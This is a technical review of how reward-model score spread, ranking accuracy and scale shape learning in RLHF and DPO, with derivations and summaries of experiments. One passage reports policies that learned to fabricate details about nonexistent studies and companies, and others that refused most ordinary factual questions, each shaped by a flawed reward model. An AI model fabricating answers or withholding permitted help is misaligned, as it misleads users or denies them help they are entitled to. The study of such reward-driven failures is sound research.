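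The next table shows the effect of shrinking the proxy's differences tenfold while keeping their order and relative size the same. Gains are in units of $\sigma_q$.

| Proxy spread $\sigma_r$ | $\beta$ | KL divergence | True gain at $\rho = 0.27$ | True gain at $\rho = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.027 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 1 |

At a fixed $\beta$, the compressed reward gives a tenth of the gain because the penalty now keeps the policy very close to its starting point. Dividing $\beta$ by ten fully restores the original result. Comparing reward models at the same $\beta$ therefore partly measures the scale of their scores. To measure how well they rank and space the responses to each prompt, one can compare them at equal KL divergence.

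Compression is harmless at a fixed KL divergence only if the reward model's errors shrink along with its useful differences. Suppose the proxy reward is the sum of a useful part, equal to true quality times a constant, and an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the useful part also has a standard deviation of 0.1, the correlation $\rho$ between the proxy and true quality is 0.71. If the useful part shrinks to 0.01 and the error stays the same, $\rho$ falls to 0.10, and no choice of $\beta$ or learning rate can restore it. Small differences are therefore a much worse problem when they come from a weak signal than when they come from a scale factor. A developer can't distinguish the two cases from the reward variance alone. In this example, the variance falls only by about half, from 0.02 to 0.0101, while the correlation falls by a factor of about seven.

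### Critic error as noise

PPO is also affected by errors in its learned critic, which RLOO and GRPO don't use. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the prompt's expected reward as the baseline that minimises the variance of the gradient estimate, and PPO's critic has to learn this value. (The exact minimum is at the average reward weighted by $\|g\|^2$, which equals the expected reward when the size of the score function is unrelated to the reward.) With $\lambda = 1$, a critic error $e(x)$ that is constant throughout the response shifts every advantage for the prompt by $e(x)$. This doesn't change the expected update, but it adds a noise term $e(x)\,g(x,y)$ for each sampled response. This noise doesn't shrink when the reward model's within-prompt differences do, unlike the scatter from the deviations themselves.

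Suppose that the scores have a total variance of 1, of which 74% lies between prompts, and that the critic explains 80% of the between-prompt part. The critic leaves an error variance of $0.2 \times 0.74 \approx 0.15$, compared with a within-prompt variance of 0.26, so critic error accounts for more than a third of the variance of the advantages. If the size of the score function is unrelated to the advantage, estimating the gradient as precisely as with a perfect critic takes about 57% more samples. If the within-prompt variance falls to 0.026 while the critic's error stays the same, the error variance is nearly six times the within-prompt variance, and the same precision takes 6.7 times as many samples as with a perfect critic.

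*S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reaches a related conclusion at the token level. When the critic is inaccurate, the single score for the whole response dominates the advantage of most of its tokens, so the update pushes nearly all of them in the same direction. If the critic's estimates also have little covariance with the final reward, the advantages retain almost all of the reward's variance. The paper's remedy is to divide the score among sentences and then among tokens. This changes which parts of a response receive credit but adds no information about which of two responses is better.

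RLOO's baseline also has an error, because it averages the rewards of only a few other responses. The variance of that error is the within-prompt variance divided by $G-1$, where $G$ is the number of responses per prompt. With three responses and a within-prompt variance of 0.26, the error variance is 0.13, slightly below the critic's 0.15. If the within-prompt variance falls to 0.026, RLOO's error variance falls to 0.013, while the critic's remains at 0.15.

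## Theory: how small reward differences enter DPO

DPO trains on which of two responses was preferred, not on their reward scores, so a small reward difference does not directly shrink its gradient as it shrinks a policy gradient. Instead, a small difference makes the preference labels less reliable. Human labelers choose nearly at random when two responses are that close, and if a reward model does the labeling, small scoring errors can reverse the label.

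### The DPO gradient

Write $h$ for the implicit margin of a pair, so that the DPO loss on the pair is $-\log\sigma(h)$. Rafailov and colleagues derive the gradient. With its sign reversed, it gives the direction in which a training step moves the parameters:

$$-\nabla L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \beta\,\sigma(-h)\,\big[g(x,y_w) - g(x,y_l)\big],$$

where $g$ is the gradient of a response's log-probability, as before. The bracket makes the winner more likely relative to the loser. The weight $\sigma(-h)$ depends on how the policy already orders the pair: it is 0.5 when $h = 0$, 0.05 when $h = 3$ and 0.95 when $h = -3$. The true reward gap appears nowhere. Training normally starts with the policy equal to the reference policy, so every implicit margin is zero and every pair has a weight of exactly 0.5, whether the winner is far better or only marginally so.

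Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, use this weight to argue that pairs with small implicit margins give the strongest training signal. But they compute the margins with one preference-trained model and use the selected pairs to train another. The second model starts with a margin of zero on every pair, so the weight is initially the same for all pairs. A small implicit margin also doesn't imply a small reward gap, since the policy may not yet have learned a large one.

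### When people supply the labels

Suppose that $y_1$ is truly better than $y_2$ by $\delta$, and that people prefer it with the Bradley–Terry probability $p = \sigma(\delta)$. Let $\Delta g = g(x,y_1) - g(x,y_2)$. At the start of training, a label in favour of $y_1$ moves the parameters along $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\Delta g$, and a label in favour of $y_2$ moves them equally far in the opposite direction. The expected first step is therefore along

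$$\frac{\beta}{2}\big[p - (1-p)\big]\Delta g = \frac{\beta}{2}(2p-1)\,\Delta g = \frac{\beta}{2}\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\delta}{2}\Big)\Delta g.$$

For a small gap $\delta$, the expected step is close to $\tfrac{\beta}{4}\delta\,\Delta g$, so it shrinks in proportion to the gap. This happens because the individual steps, which don't shrink, mostly cancel.

How many labels does it take for the expected step to stand out from this noise? If each label counts as $+1$ or $-1$, the average of $n$ independent labels has mean $2p-1$ and standard error $\sqrt{(1-(2p-1)^2)/n}$. The mean is two standard errors from zero when

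$$n = \frac{4}{\sinh^2(\delta/2)} \approx \frac{16}{\delta^2} \quad\text{for small } \delta.$$

| True gap $\delta$ | Probability $p$ of preferring the better response | Mean label $2p-1$ | Labels for two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.76 | about 3 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.46 | about 15 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.10 | about 400 |
| 0.02 | 0.505 | 0.01 | about 40,000 |

These labels can come from different pairs. If people slightly prefer clearer wording, 400 pairs that differ in clarity can provide the evidence with one label each, because their $\Delta g$ vectors point partly in the same direction. Labels on other prompts don't provide this kind of evidence about a small difference that is specific to one prompt.

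A higher learning rate can compensate for uniformly smaller rewards in a policy gradient, but it does not solve the problem in DPO. The label noise in DPO does not shrink with the reward differences, so a higher learning rate amplifies the noise along with the signal.

With enough labels, DPO recovers the size of the gap, although no single label contains it. For any implicit margin $h$ of $y_1$ over $y_2$, the expected step is along $\beta\,[p - \sigma(h)]\,\Delta g$, which is zero when $h = \delta$. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) states the general result that the margin that minimises the expected loss is the log odds of the preference. However, learning a small gap lowers the expected loss very little. Moving the margin from 0 to $\delta$ lowers it from 0.693 to 0.688 if $\delta = 0.2$, but to 0.365 if $\delta = 2$.

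All this assumes that a true gap exists. Wills and colleagues point out that score differences must sum to zero around any three responses, but real preferences need not follow this rule. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 0.55, DPO can do no better than set all three margins to zero, however much data or model capacity it has.

### When a reward model supplies the labels

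A developer can also generate responses, score them, and use the scores to pick winners. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this in its main experiments, taking the highest-scoring response to each prompt as the winner and the lowest-scoring one as the loser.

The labels are then no longer random, because the reward model labels a given pair the same way every time. If $\hat\delta$ is the explicit margin, the first step is along $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{sign}(\hat\delta)\,\Delta g$, so a gap of 0.01 counts as much as a gap of 3. (GRPO with two samples per prompt also keeps only the sign.) A reward model that orders every pair correctly but gives nearly equal scores, like the slow teacher in Razin and colleagues' theorem, therefore produces the same labels for a fixed set of pairs as the gold reward would. This kind of DPO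 is affected by the reward model's ranking accuracy on the selected pairs but not by the spread of its scores.

The drawback is that DPO treats the reward model's scoring errors as preferences. Suppose that the explicit margin equals the true gap plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The reward model then almost never picks the wrong winner when the true gap is 2, but it does so 34% of the time at a gap of 0.2 and 49% of the time at 0.01. DPO takes a full-sized step on each wrong label. Relabelling a pair with the same reward model doesn't help, because it repeats its mistake, whereas further human labels would eventually reveal the better response. A consistent bias is worse. If the errors favour long responses, close pairs will train the policy to write longer responses, and adding more close pairs will strengthen this effect.

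A developer can avoid this by keeping the explicit margin as a probability. The loss

$$-\,\sigma(\hat\delta)\log\sigma(h) \;-\; \sigma(-\hat\delta)\log\sigma(-h),$$

where $h$ and $\hat\delta$ compare the same two responses in the same order, has the same gradient as the average over many labels sampled with probability $\sigma(\hat\delta)$. It has no label noise, and a small gap causes a small step. But it depends on the scale of the scores, so a reward model with compressed scores would now teach very little. Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, classify losses by whether they need reward differences or only preference labels, and present the second kind as suited to cases where noise hides the exact difference. With a reward model, the estimated difference is available, and picking a winner outright throws it away.

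### Why one label per pair pushes margins too far

The expected step vanishes at $h = \delta$ because labels favouring the worse response offset those favouring the better one. Most preference datasets have only one or a few labels per pair, so a pair may have no labels favouring the worse response. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a true preference of 0.8 that can appear to be 1 in a small sample. With that preference, three labels all favour the better response 51% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model can fit unanimous labels only with an infinite reward gap, so the optimal policy on this data gives the losing response zero probability for any $\beta$.

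Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) prove in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that the implicit margins are infinite at every global minimum of the DPO loss if no response appears in more than one pair and each response has its own parameter. A larger $\beta$ doesn't change this. The winner also doesn't have to become more likely, because some of the global minima put nearly all the probability on responses that appear nowhere in the data.

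In the same setting it is easy to calculate how fast a margin grows. Under gradient flow on the summed loss, each pair's margin obeys $dh/dt = 2\beta^2\sigma(-h)$, and therefore

$$h + e^{h} - 1 = 2\beta^2 t.$$

The left side is 0.42 at $h = 0.2$ and 8.4 at $h = 2$. Every pair follows this path regardless of its true gap, so a pair with a gap of 0.2 reaches its correct margin about 20 times sooner than a pair with a gap of 2, and no single stopping time suits both. If training with $\beta = 0.1$ continues until the margins are 2, the odds between the two responses with a gap of 0.2 will have changed by a factor of about 485 million instead of the correct 7.4.

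Real networks share parameters between pairs, so conflicting labels on similar pairs can limit the margins, and developers usually stop training long before the loss reaches its minimum. This may explain why *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) argues that DPO has the opposite problem, underfitting when true preferences are close to 50% because the policy can't distinguish the preferred response from the other. Which failure occurs probably depends on whether the network treats similar pairs alike or memorises each one. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that standard RLHF overfits less because its reward models underfit the labels, which keeps their score gaps finite.

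### Losses with a finite target, an offset or a weight

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimisation (IPO) as a remedy. It replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared one and, in the notation used here, minimises $(h - \tfrac12)^2$ up to a constant factor. Their simplest example has two responses, a reference policy that produces each half the time, and people who always prefer the first. DPO trains the policy to produce the first response 100% of the time, whatever the penalty coefficient. With IPO, the policy produces it 62% of the time when the coefficient is 1 and 99.3% of the time when it is 0.1, so the coefficient controls the result.

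Rho (2025) argues in *Margin Adaptive DPO* that IPO gives every pair the same target of 1/2, which is too high for close pairs and too low for clear ones. This is right when all the labels for a pair agree. When they conflict, the margin $h$ that minimises $p\,(h-\tfrac12)^2 + (1-p)(h+\tfrac12)^2$ is $(2p-1)/2$, or 0.05 for a true gap of 0.2 and 0.38 for a gap of 2. With enough labels, IPO therefore still learns something about the size of the gap. It doesn't need fewer labels than DPO, because the first step from each label is again the same size regardless of the gap.

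Other losses use the explicit margin. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) requires the winner to lead by an amount that depends on the score difference. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives the loss as $-\log\sigma(h - \Delta)$, where the offset $\Delta$ increases with the explicit margin. The weight at the start of training becomes $\sigma(\Delta)$, which is 0.88 for an offset of 2 and 0.55 for an offset of 0.2. Clear pairs gain influence, but a near-tie keeps a weight of at least 0.5 and can still do harm if its label is wrong.

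SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference policy, multiplies the difference in average log-probability per token by $\beta$ and then subtracts an offset $\gamma$ that is the same for every pair. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, used it to train a model with 2.8 billion parameters. On pairs with small reward gaps, lowering $\gamma$ from 6 to 1 raised the win rate from 3.2% to 49.5%, while on pairs with large gaps the win rate hardly changed (31.5% to 30.2%). However, $\beta$ was 2 in the small-gap runs and 10 in the large-gap runs, so an offset of 6 required a log-probability difference of 3 on the small-gap pairs and only 0.6 on the large-gap pairs. The greater sensitivity to $\gamma$ on small-gap pairs may therefore be due to the data, the fivefold larger required difference, or both.

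Rho's method, MADPO, multiplies the DPO loss on each pair by a weight computed from a reward model's explicit margin. It is meant to strengthen the signal from close pairs, the opposite of what an offset does. If people label pairs at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities, the weights move the optimal margin for a close pair from $\delta$ to a chosen multiple of $\delta$. With one label per pair, the weights can't do this, because multiplying a loss by a positive number doesn't move its minimum. Whether amplifying close pairs is wise depends on whether their small reward gaps are real, and Rho acknowledges the risk of fitting noise.

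A simple noise-aware loss assumes that a fixed share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong and gives the reverse label weight $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, every margin stops at $\log(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$. This keeps margins finite, but 2.2 is still eleven times too high for a pair with a reward gap of 0.2, because close pairs have far more wrong labels than clear ones.

Fisch and colleagues propose a distillation loss, $(\hat\delta - h)^2$, that uses no preference labels and trains the implicit margin $h$ to match the explicit margin $\hat\delta$. Its first step is proportional to $\hat\delta$, so a scoring error of 0.1 that reverses a near-tie causes a small step in the wrong direction, whereas ordinary DPO would take a full-sized one. They prove that if the training pairs cover every possible response, the best policy under this loss is also the best policy for the KL-regularised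 reward objective. The scale of the reward model's scores has no effect when they are used only to pick a winner, but under this loss it matters relative to $\beta$.

| Loss | Use of the explicit margin | Best implicit margin for a pair with one label |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | none, once the winner is known | infinite |
| IPO | none, once the winner is known | 1/2 |
| DPO with an offset | lead that the winner must have | infinite |
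| MADPO | weight on the pair's loss | infinite |
| Fixed noise rate $\varepsilon$ | none, once the winner is known | $\log\big((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon\big)$ |
| Labels kept as probabilities | probability of each label | the explicit margin |
| Distillation | target for the implicit margin | the explicit margin |

### Preference variance

Guo and colleagues tried to carry the theory of reward variance over to DPO. The policy's implicit rewards define a probability $p_\theta(x; y_i, y_j) = \sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_i) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_j))$ that one response beats another. Preference variance, or PVar, is the variance of this probability when the policy writes both responses independently:

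$$\mathrm{PVar}_\theta[x] = \mathrm{Var}_{y_i,\,y_j \sim \pi_\theta}\big[p_\theta(x; y_i, y_j)\big].$$

Swapping the two responses turns $p$ into $1-p$, so the mean is always 1/2 and PVar lies between 0 and 0.25. Guo and colleagues also define an offline version so that developers can select prompts before training. It replaces the implicit rewards with a fixed reward model's scores, and they estimate it from the initial policy's five responses to each prompt.

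For small score differences, $\sigma(\hat\delta) - \tfrac12 \approx \hat\delta/4$. The average squared difference between two responses is twice the reward variance, so offline PVar is about one eighth of the reward variance. The two measures differ at large gaps, where PVar levels off, so one response with an extreme score can't dominate it. Responses with very similar rewards can't have a high reward variance, although Guo and colleagues give that possibility as their reason for preferring PVar.

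Their Theorem 4.1 states that

$$\|\nabla L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x)\| \;\le\; 8\,\beta\,T\,M\;\mathrm{PVar}_\theta[x]^{1/3},$$

with $T$ the maximum response length and $M$ the sensitivity of the logits, much as in Razin and colleagues' bound. This can't hold for ordinary DPO. At the start of training all implicit rewards are zero, every $p_\theta$ is 1/2 and the online PVar is zero, so the theorem implies that there is no gradient and DPO can never begin. Yet the gradient on a labelled pair is not zero. Take the policy with two responses from the discussion of policy gradients, with $\theta = 0$, $\beta = 0.1$ and a label that favours the better response. The gradient has size $0.1 \times 0.5 \times 1 = 0.05$.

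The proof draws both $y_w$ and $y_l$ from the policy, with no step that determines which is better, so the preference labels are in effect coin flips. The "winner" and the "loser" then have the same distribution, and at the start their contributions cancel on average. With $p = 1/2$, the expected step $\beta\,[p-\sigma(h)]\,\Delta g$ would pull every implicit margin back to zero and return the policy to its reference. Theorem 4.1 bounds the speed of that return.

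The theorem also holds trivially if the policy's own implicit preferences generate the labels, because $p = \sigma(h)$ makes the expected gradient zero. But it cannot hold under any labelling rule that makes the expected gradient nonzero at the first step.

Theorem 4.2 replaces online PVar with offline PVar plus an error term $\Xi$:

$$\|\nabla L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x)\| \;\le\; 8\,\beta\,T\,M\,\big(\widehat{\mathrm{PVar}}[x] + \Xi\big)^{1/3}.$$

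Part of $\Xi$ is twice the largest difference, over all responses, between the implicit reward and the reward model's score. The rest grows with the reward model's error and with the policy's distance from its starting point. At the start the implicit rewards are zero, so $\Xi$ is at least twice the largest absolute score. The bounds inside the proof already limit any DPO gradient to $4\beta TM$, and the theorem improves on this only if $\widehat{\mathrm{PVar}}[x] + \Xi$ is below 1/8. That is impossible if even one possible response has a score above 1/16. Even after subtracting the best constant from the prompt's scores, they would all have to lie within 1/8 of one another. The error terms are therefore too large at the start of training unless the reward model gives all responses nearly the same score, although Guo and colleagues infer from their good training results that the terms are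 small enough in practice.

A corrected bound is available for the first step, if the initial policy writes both responses and the labels are random draws with the reward model's Bradley–Terry probabilities. The expected step is then the average of $\beta\,(p - \tfrac12)\,\Delta g$ over pairs, the average of $(p-\tfrac12)^2$ is exactly the offline PVar, and Cauchy–Schwarz gives

$$\|\nabla L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x)\| \;\le\; \beta\,M\sqrt{2\,T\;\widehat{\mathrm{PVar}}[x]}.$$

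Under this assumption, prompts with low offline PVar have small expected gradients at the start of training. If the winner is instead always the response that the reward model scores higher, $(p-\tfrac12)^2$ is 1/4 however small the reward gap, and the bound no longer depends on PVar. Guo and colleagues labelled the pairs in their main experiments this way, so gradient size does not explain why training on high-PVar prompts produced better models there. A more likely reason is that the pairs from those prompts had larger reward gaps, so the reward model was more likely to rank them correctly.

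## Training experiments that change the reward model

The theorems prove that a policy can learn slowly from an accurate reward model. They don't show how often this happens with real reward models, or whether a developer could compensate with larger update steps. The direct test is to train the same policy with several reward models and compare the results. The weakness of this test is that two reward models rarely differ in only one way, since a model that gives a prompt's responses more widely spread rewards usually ranks them differently too.

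### Six reward models for one policy

Razin and colleagues tested their 2025 theorems on Pythia-2.8B, an open language model that they first fine-tuned on demonstrations. They used ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the gold reward, so the experiments involved no new human judgements. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with several responses per prompt. They used about 33,000 prompts to train reward models and another 8,284 for reinforcement learning.

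Five of the reward models started from the fine-tuned policy and learned from pairs labelled by ArmoRM. They differed in whether 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of the prompts had pairs of on-policy responses. The remaining prompts had pairs from UltraFeedback, which other models had written. The sixth was ArmoRM with its scores multiplied by 0.001 on half of the reinforcement learning prompts. This compressed model ranks every pair correctly but barely separates the responses to those prompts.

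| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% on-policy pairs | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% on-policy pairs | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% on-policy pairs | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Compressed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| ArmoRM (gold reward) | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

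The researchers trained the policy with RLOO three times for each reward model, using two responses per prompt and $\beta = 0.05$. They measured the rise in gold reward after one epoch, which they count as half the prompts. Across the six reward models, this rise had a correlation of 0.834 with reward variance, −0.283 with on-policy accuracy, and 0.940 with an average of variance and accuracy. For the first couple of epochs, training with one of the imperfect reward models raised the gold reward faster than training with the gold reward itself.

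This early lead did not last over the full six epochs. The gold reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models than under ArmoRM, and in some cases it may fall if training continues. The policies trained with perfectly accurate scores also reached any given level of gold reward with less KL divergence from their starting point. That fits the approximation $\rho\,\sigma_q\sqrt{2D}$ for the true gain, which doesn't depend on the spread of the proxy.

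The design holds the starting policy, prompts and algorithm fixed, but it separates variance from accuracy less well than the correlations suggest. Ranking the five trained reward models by variance gives the same order as ranking them by on-policy accuracy. The negative correlation with accuracy comes almost entirely from the artificial compressed model, which has an accuracy of 1 while the others lie between 0.587 and 0.660. With only six data points, the usual 95% interval for the correlation of 0.834 is also wide, running from about 0.07 to 0.98.

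Four repeats with the smaller Pythia-1B gave much lower correlations between reward variance and gold gain.

| Experiment | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Average of variance and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.834 | −0.283 | 0.940 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.409 | 0.290 | 0.892 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.259 | 0.050 | 0.286 |
| Pythia-1B, different gold reward | 0.391 | 0.264 | 0.732 |
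| Pythia-1B, scores rescaled to equal average variance | 0.279 | 0.416 | 0.808 |

The figure of 0.834 is therefore the most favourable of five. Razin and colleagues attribute the weak result in the third row to the similar variances of the five trained reward models, which all fell between 0.685 and 0.755. The combined measure performed better in three of the four repeats. However, it averages variance with accuracy, which has no basis in the theory. The theory suggests that the two act together through a covariance.

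That covariance can be estimated. For a small step, the true gain should be proportional to $\rho\,\sigma_r$, the within-prompt correlation times the within-prompt standard deviation of the proxy. If scores and quality are jointly normal, an on-policy accuracy of $a$ implies $\rho = \sin(\pi(a - \tfrac12))$. The published rank correlations are consistent with only one ordering of the six reward models by gold gain, so the estimates can be compared with that ordering. For the compressed model, the estimate assumes that all the signal comes from the half of the prompts whose scores are unchanged.

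| Reward model | Estimated $\rho\,\sigma_r$ | Place by gold gain after one epoch |
|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.38 | 3 |
| 75% on-policy pairs | 0.37 | 2 |
| 50% on-policy pairs | 0.32 | 1 |
| 25% on-policy pairs | 0.24 | 4 |
| Compressed ArmoRM | 0.24 | 5 |
| 0% on-policy pairs | 0.15 | 6 |

The match is fairly good, with two exceptions. Training was slower with the reward model that had seen no on-policy responses than with the compressed model, even though the former had almost three times the variance. The estimate for the gold reward is 0.51, so it should have outperformed all six models, but early in training it didn't, possibly because the trained reward models started from the same network as the policy. They may respond mainly to features that the policy can easily learn to produce, whereas some of ArmoRM's distinctions may yield little gradient.

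### Could a larger step undo the slowness?

The variances above depend on how Razin and colleagues put the reward models on a common scale. For each model, they scored ten responses to each of 500 prompts and divided all scores by the standard deviation of the 5,000 results. The total variance is then 1, and the "reward variance" in the table is the share within prompts. ArmoRM's 0.256 means that about three quarters of the variation in its scores is between prompts. RLOO discards this between-prompt variation, but the variation still increases the standard deviation used for scaling, which shrinks the within-prompt differences the policy learns from.

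This scaling would exactly cancel a uniform compression, because dividing by a standard deviation a thousand times smaller restores the original scores. The compression in this experiment still has an effect after scaling only because half of the prompts kept their scores. The compressed model's variance averages 0.111, with roughly 0.22 on those prompts, close to ArmoRM's 0.256, and almost zero on the others. In effect, the experiment removes the training signal from half of the prompts. A higher learning rate can't restore that signal, because it enlarges the updates from both halves equally.

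The appendix reports, without giving figures, that changing the learning rate or the KL coefficient had no noticeable effect on the trends. The last row of the correlation table gives a more informative check, in which the researchers divided each reward model's scores by their typical within-prompt spread so that all six had the same average variance during training. The correlation between the original variance and the gold gain fell from 0.409 to 0.279, and the correlation with on-policy accuracy rose from 0.290 to 0.416. A scale effect would produce changes in these directions, but with six reward models neither change is large enough to be conclusive. The runs also used Adam, which already compensates for most of a uniform change in scale.

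GRPO would be a more informative test, because its group normalisation would restore the signal on the prompts with compressed rewards. Razin and colleagues ran GRPO only with public reward models, not with the compressed one.

Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025) raise reward variance directly in *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, but their results don't settle the question either. They replace the scores of a group of responses with new ones that have the largest possible variance while keeping the same order, the same probability-weighted mean and a fixed range. They report that GRPO trains significantly faster with the new scores. Group normalisation cancels any uniform stretching, so the speed-up has to come from a change in the spacing between scores. Their method pushes the scores to the ends of the range, with at most one value in between. With a range from 0 to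 1 and four equally likely responses, scores of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4 become 1, 0.9, 0 and 0. The GRPO advantage of the second response rises from 0.30 to 0.89, although its original score was only slightly above average. Whether that helps depends on whether the second response really is better than the other two.

### Public reward models and other policies

In a second set of runs, Razin and colleagues trained six policies from the Pythia and Llama families with four public reward models. These runs show how existing reward models behave with different policies, but they don't isolate the effect of any single property because the reward models differ in size, training data and many other respects.

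One of the four reward models, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest reward variance for every policy. With RLOO, it also produced the largest rise in its own score for every policy. But it ranked only 64% to 68% of on-policy pairs correctly, compared with 70% to 76% for the other three. Its gain in gold reward was the lowest for four policies and the second lowest for the other two. The shortfall was large only for the Pythia policies. For Llama-3.2-3B, for example, training with RM-Gemma-2B raised the gold reward by 0.243, compared with 0.272 for the best reward model.

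The table gives the gold gains for the three policies that the researchers trained with both algorithms.

| Policy | Algorithm | RM-Gemma-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | RLOO | 0.108 | 0.173 | 0.148 | 0.176 |
| Pythia-1B | GRPO | 0.080 | 0.101 | 0.067 | 0.131 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | RLOO | 0.274 | 0.320 | 0.278 | 0.280 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GRPO | 0.279 | 0.274 | 0.281 | 0.290 |
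| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | RLOO | 0.101 | 0.097 | 0.124 | 0.105 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | GRPO | 0.140 | 0.139 | 0.159 | 0.150 |

With RLOO, the best reward model depends on the policy, which is consistent with the theorem about two policies. For Pythia-1B, however, the top two reward models are within the error of the runs. GRM-Gemma-2-2B had the lowest variance of the four reward models throughout, but it still gave Pythia-1B its largest gain with both algorithms.

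According to the settings in the appendix, each prompt had two sampled responses, so GRPO kept only the sign of the score difference, and reward variance can't have set the size of its updates. RM-Gemma-2B's own score still rose the most for all three policies. This is partly a matter of scale, because scores with a wider within-prompt spread have more room to rise. But RM-Gemma-2B also ranks first for every policy when each rise is divided by the within-prompt standard deviation, with 1.28 for Llama-3.2-1B compared with 0.70 to 1.03 for the other reward models, so something else about its scores made them easy to raise. A fast-rising training reward is therefore poor evidence that a reward model is good for training.

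### Equally accurate reward models can teach different behaviour

Experiments can also separate a reward model's accuracy from its other properties by holding accuracy constant. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama policies with two reward models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama, that each ranked 79.8% of held-out pairs correctly. They then asked each policy about 300 nonexistent studies, laws, companies and other things.

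Policies trained with the Qwen-based reward model made up details in 97% to 100% of cases, up from 83% and 95% before reinforcement learning. Policies trained with the Llama-based reward model did so in 17% and 30% of cases, but they also left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look the answer up instead. The Qwen-based reward model gave higher scores to confident detail and the Llama-based one to apparent diligence, and neither checked facts.

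The two reward models drew on the same pool of preference pairs, but the Qwen-based one matched the other's accuracy with 3,000 pairs instead of 20,000, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the base model. It still shows that overall accuracy may not reveal which kinds of response a reward model gets wrong, and the policy learns from those errors.

### Forecasting the effect of an edit

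Within-prompt covariance might be a better measure than accuracy or variance if both are incomplete. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, using the same Qwen policies and the Qwen-based reward model. They made controlled edits to the reward model and fixed their forecasts before training began.

The edits changed how much the reward model's scores depended on four features: headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries, and lists of external resources. To make an edit, the researchers retrained the reward model on pairs that included a response and a copy without the feature, and shifted the label towards one or the other. They also trained a placebo model to reproduce the original scores on the same 5,997 pairs. They used eight models with different combinations of edits, plus the placebo, to train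 each of six starting policies for 200 steps with RLOO, giving 54 runs. Runs from the same starting policy used the same random seed and prompt order. Comparing an edited run with its placebo run therefore isolates the effect of the edit much better than comparing unrelated reward models would.

For a feature $f$, such as the number of headers in a response, the forecast is

$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[f] \;\approx\; \kappa\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_x(f,\; r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}})\big].$$

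This is the covariance from policy gradient theory, with a feature in place of true quality and the change in reward in place of the reward. The researchers computed it from only 16 sampled responses for each of 200 prompts, scored by both reward models. The factor $\kappa$ stands for how far training has progressed.

In two of the eight combinations, responses grew until 48% of them in one and 30% in the other hit the length limit. The researchers excluded both combinations from the main results, as the analysis plan required. The remaining six gave 24 changes in features. For 20 of these, the forecast had the same sign for all six starting policies, and all 20 changes went in the forecast direction. The covariance also explained 82% of the variation in the size of the changes in headers, list markers and response length. The researchers fitted $\kappa$ to the results, so the 82% measures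 how well the forecast captured relative sizes. A single $\kappa$ for all three features did just as well as a separate one for each.

A simpler forecast, based on how much the score fell when the researchers deleted a feature, also got all 20 directions right but explained only 50% of the variation. Almost the whole gap between the two forecasts came from response length, where the covariance explained 84% of the variation and the deletion-based forecast explained 7%. No edit targeted length, but a reward model that favours headers more strongly may also give higher scores to the long responses that contain them, and the policy learns from the total change in score.

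In the best test of the method, Wang and colleagues actually replaced the reward model. They started from three policies and switched to one of three other reward models, two of them trained on more data and one built on Llama. With $\kappa$ kept from the earlier runs, the covariance predicted all seven stable directions correctly and explained 66% of the variation in size. A GRPO version of the original experiment gave similar results, with 22 of 22 directions correct and 75% of the variation in size explained.

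### Early rankings that reversed

Developers care more about whether an edit improves true quality than about how it changes headers and length, so Wang and colleagues applied the same formula to the gap between proxy reward and gold reward. Two stronger reward models provided the gold reward. After 20 to 30 steps, the rank correlation between the forecast and actual effects of the six edits was 0.94 for the gap and 0.89 for gold reward. By steps 160 to 200, the correlation for the gap had fallen to −0.77.

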